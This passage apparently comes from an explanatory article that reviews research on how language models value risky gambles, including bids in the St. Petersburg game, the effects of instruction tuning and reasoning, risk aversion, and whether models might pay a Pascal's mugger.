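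They also compared three pairs of Qwen models to see the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a text predictor to follow requests. At a temperature of 0, the tuned model bid less than its partner in 25 of 48 comparisons and more in 5. The number of patterns at the mathematical limit fell from 17 to 8 out of 42. Human-like patterns rose from 2 to 5, but at a temperature of 0.7 they fell from 3 to 1. In these three pairs, which all come from one model family, tuning seems to lower bids without giving the models a consistent reason to bid less.

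### Explanations for a $10 bid

The rules of the game give the probabilities, so the bids show only how a model uses them, not what its prior is. Several ways of choosing could lead to a bid of $10 or $20.

Huang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned which numbers are reasonable answers to such questions, may be cautious in general, or may adapt to risk as people do. The results from the variants are evidence against the third explanation but do not distinguish between the first two.

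The prompt may have encouraged a convention, since the median bids of $10 and $20 are the first two example numbers it gave. But the models weren't simply copying examples, because they also bid $21, which was not one of them.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) provide evidence in *Mimicry Without Understanding* that models copy what they read about human choices. They gave GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 a description of two equally valuable currencies, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, the models read that people preferred larger amounts of Tenits to smaller amounts of Tanas, such as 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. These choices show only that people like more money, but the models then favoured Tenits. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the summary, the more the models showed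 it, even though the text described it as a bias. Similarly, a model that has read that people offer a few dollars to play the St. Petersburg game could offer a similar amount without weighing the prizes. However, both models are now old, and they read the descriptions in their prompts, not in training.

Diminishing utility is another possible explanation. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that an extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, a player with $1,000 should pay at most about $11, and one with $1 million about $21. The median bids fit this range. But such a player would never pay more for the 20-toss game than for the original. The player would also bid more when richer, and only five of the 28 models did this in a human-like way. Logarithmic utility is also unbounded, so if the prizes grew fast enough, the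 game's expected utility would again be infinite.

The models may also have had too little opportunity to think. Huang and colleagues switched off reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, for most models. Only OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok-4 used it, at a medium setting, and the published counts combine their results with those of the other models.

### Choices between ordinary gambles

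In simpler choices, reasoning models follow expected payoff much more closely than conversational models do. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices such as an 80% chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500, and compared each model's choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was below 0.5 for leading conversational models such as GPT-4.1, whose choices often changed with the order of the options and with whether they were described as gains or losses. Comparisons within the Qwen and Olmo families suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference. The St. Petersburg results may therefore understate how readily a reasoning model multiplies payoffs by their probabilities.

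The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, and no probability was below 10%. The curves that Ge and colleagues fitted to the choices illustrate how little this reveals about a mugging. For a small probability p and a payoff N, their formula gives an offer a value of about

p^γ × N^σ,

where γ and σ are constants for each model. Both would be 1 for an agent that simply multiplied. The value of an offer therefore grows with N whenever the tail exponent is below σ/γ. For GPT-5.1, the estimates are σ = 0.87 and γ = 0.81, so the threshold is 1.07. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they are 0.81 and 0.84, and the threshold is 0.96. A mugger whose credibility fell like 1/N could win against the first by naming a large enough number but not against the second. Ge and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as precise, and extending them from 10% to 10⁻³⁰⁷ would be pure speculation.

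Studies disagree about whether models give small probabilities too much weight or too little. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite research in which models, like people, overweighted small probabilities when they read a description of the gamble. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) reports that in a betting task, all the models treated unlikely events as even less likely than they were. Overweighting would make a model more likely to pay the mugger.

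Risk aversion could also protect a model. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found it in all 12 models they tested. Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return varies. The researchers assumed a utility that rises with the expected return and falls with the variance (the standard deviation squared). A promise that pays N with a small probability p has an expected payoff of pN but a variance of nearly pN². Once N is large enough, raising it further would make the mugger's offer less attractive to an agent with that utility.

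It is unclear whether any model would apply the same rule to such an offer. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within the list, or adding a third option that was worse in every respect, could change how much a model favoured the original option. They also showed that a developer can fine-tune a model to have a chosen attitude to risk, so risk aversion is not a fixed property of networks.

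Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are better at weighting payoffs by their probabilities. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to compare outcomes, inferred a utility for each, and found that the utility of a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities as models grew. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that larger and more advanced models departed further from expected utility on questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six such questions, while the older Claude 2 gave it to one. These questions came from research designed to expose human biases, which may explain part of the conflict. Bini and colleagues reduced the biases by telling a model to act as a rational investor who uses expected utility, but the same instruction might make the model more likely to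 give in to a Pascal's mugging.

A model's choice can also depend on the story around a gamble. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models three options with the same expected value, set in scenes such as the last two minutes of a championship. The models chose the riskiest tactic in 86% of trials when the team was behind, and the safest in 89% when the game was tied. A scenario about changing careers reversed the pattern, and the effect disappeared when Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens a loss and Bostrom's promises a gain, so a model might respond differently to the two even if the numbers were the same.

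### Offers closer to a mugging

No published experiment appears to have tested whether language models pay in Pascal's mugging. The closest evidence is an anecdote from a discussion forum, where a user described asking chatbots to pick a number, telling them that their choice had just saved that many lives, and asking for another number. The user thought 100 was the only sensible answer, but GPT-5.2 chose a negative number, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did not choose 100 either. When asked about the scenario, Opus 4.5 replied that an AI that immediately switched to 100 would be easy to exploit.

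The models had nothing to lose by choosing 100. An agent that multiplied probability by payoff would have chosen it if it thought the user's claim was even slightly more likely to be true than its opposite. But a commenter pointed out that someone who behaves this way might be lying about which numbers save lives, in which case the possible gains and losses could cancel out. The models might also have treated the conversation as a test. A few informal conversations are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and the payoff was at most 100 lives.

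A better test would compare a model's choices with its own probability estimates. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), a model estimates its chance of succeeding at a task and decides whether to accept a contract for it. The researchers check whether it accepts only when its estimate is above some threshold, and then work out which utility function best fits its decisions. An experimenter could adapt this method by replacing the task with a stranger's promise and varying the amount promised.

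An experiment to test whether language models would pay Pascal's mugger would need to give them real choices as well as ask for their preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a single ranking to each model's answers on each topic. The rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) tested for coherent preferences in trade-offs designed for AI systems and found evidence of them in only 4 of 48 combinations of model and trade-off type. A model might therefore say it would pay the mugger but not do so when it controlled the money.

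A developer's rules could stop a model from paying a mugger without any calculation. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes a benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a moral rule, while Grok 4.2 was the most guided by outcomes among leading models. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should behave, calls for standards of honesty "substantially higher" than those in typical human ethics. A model that strictly follows such a rule would refuse to lie for a mugger, however many lives he offered to save. But the rule concerns the model's own honesty, so it doesn't cover how much to believe the mugger, and it would not apply if he asked only for five dollars.
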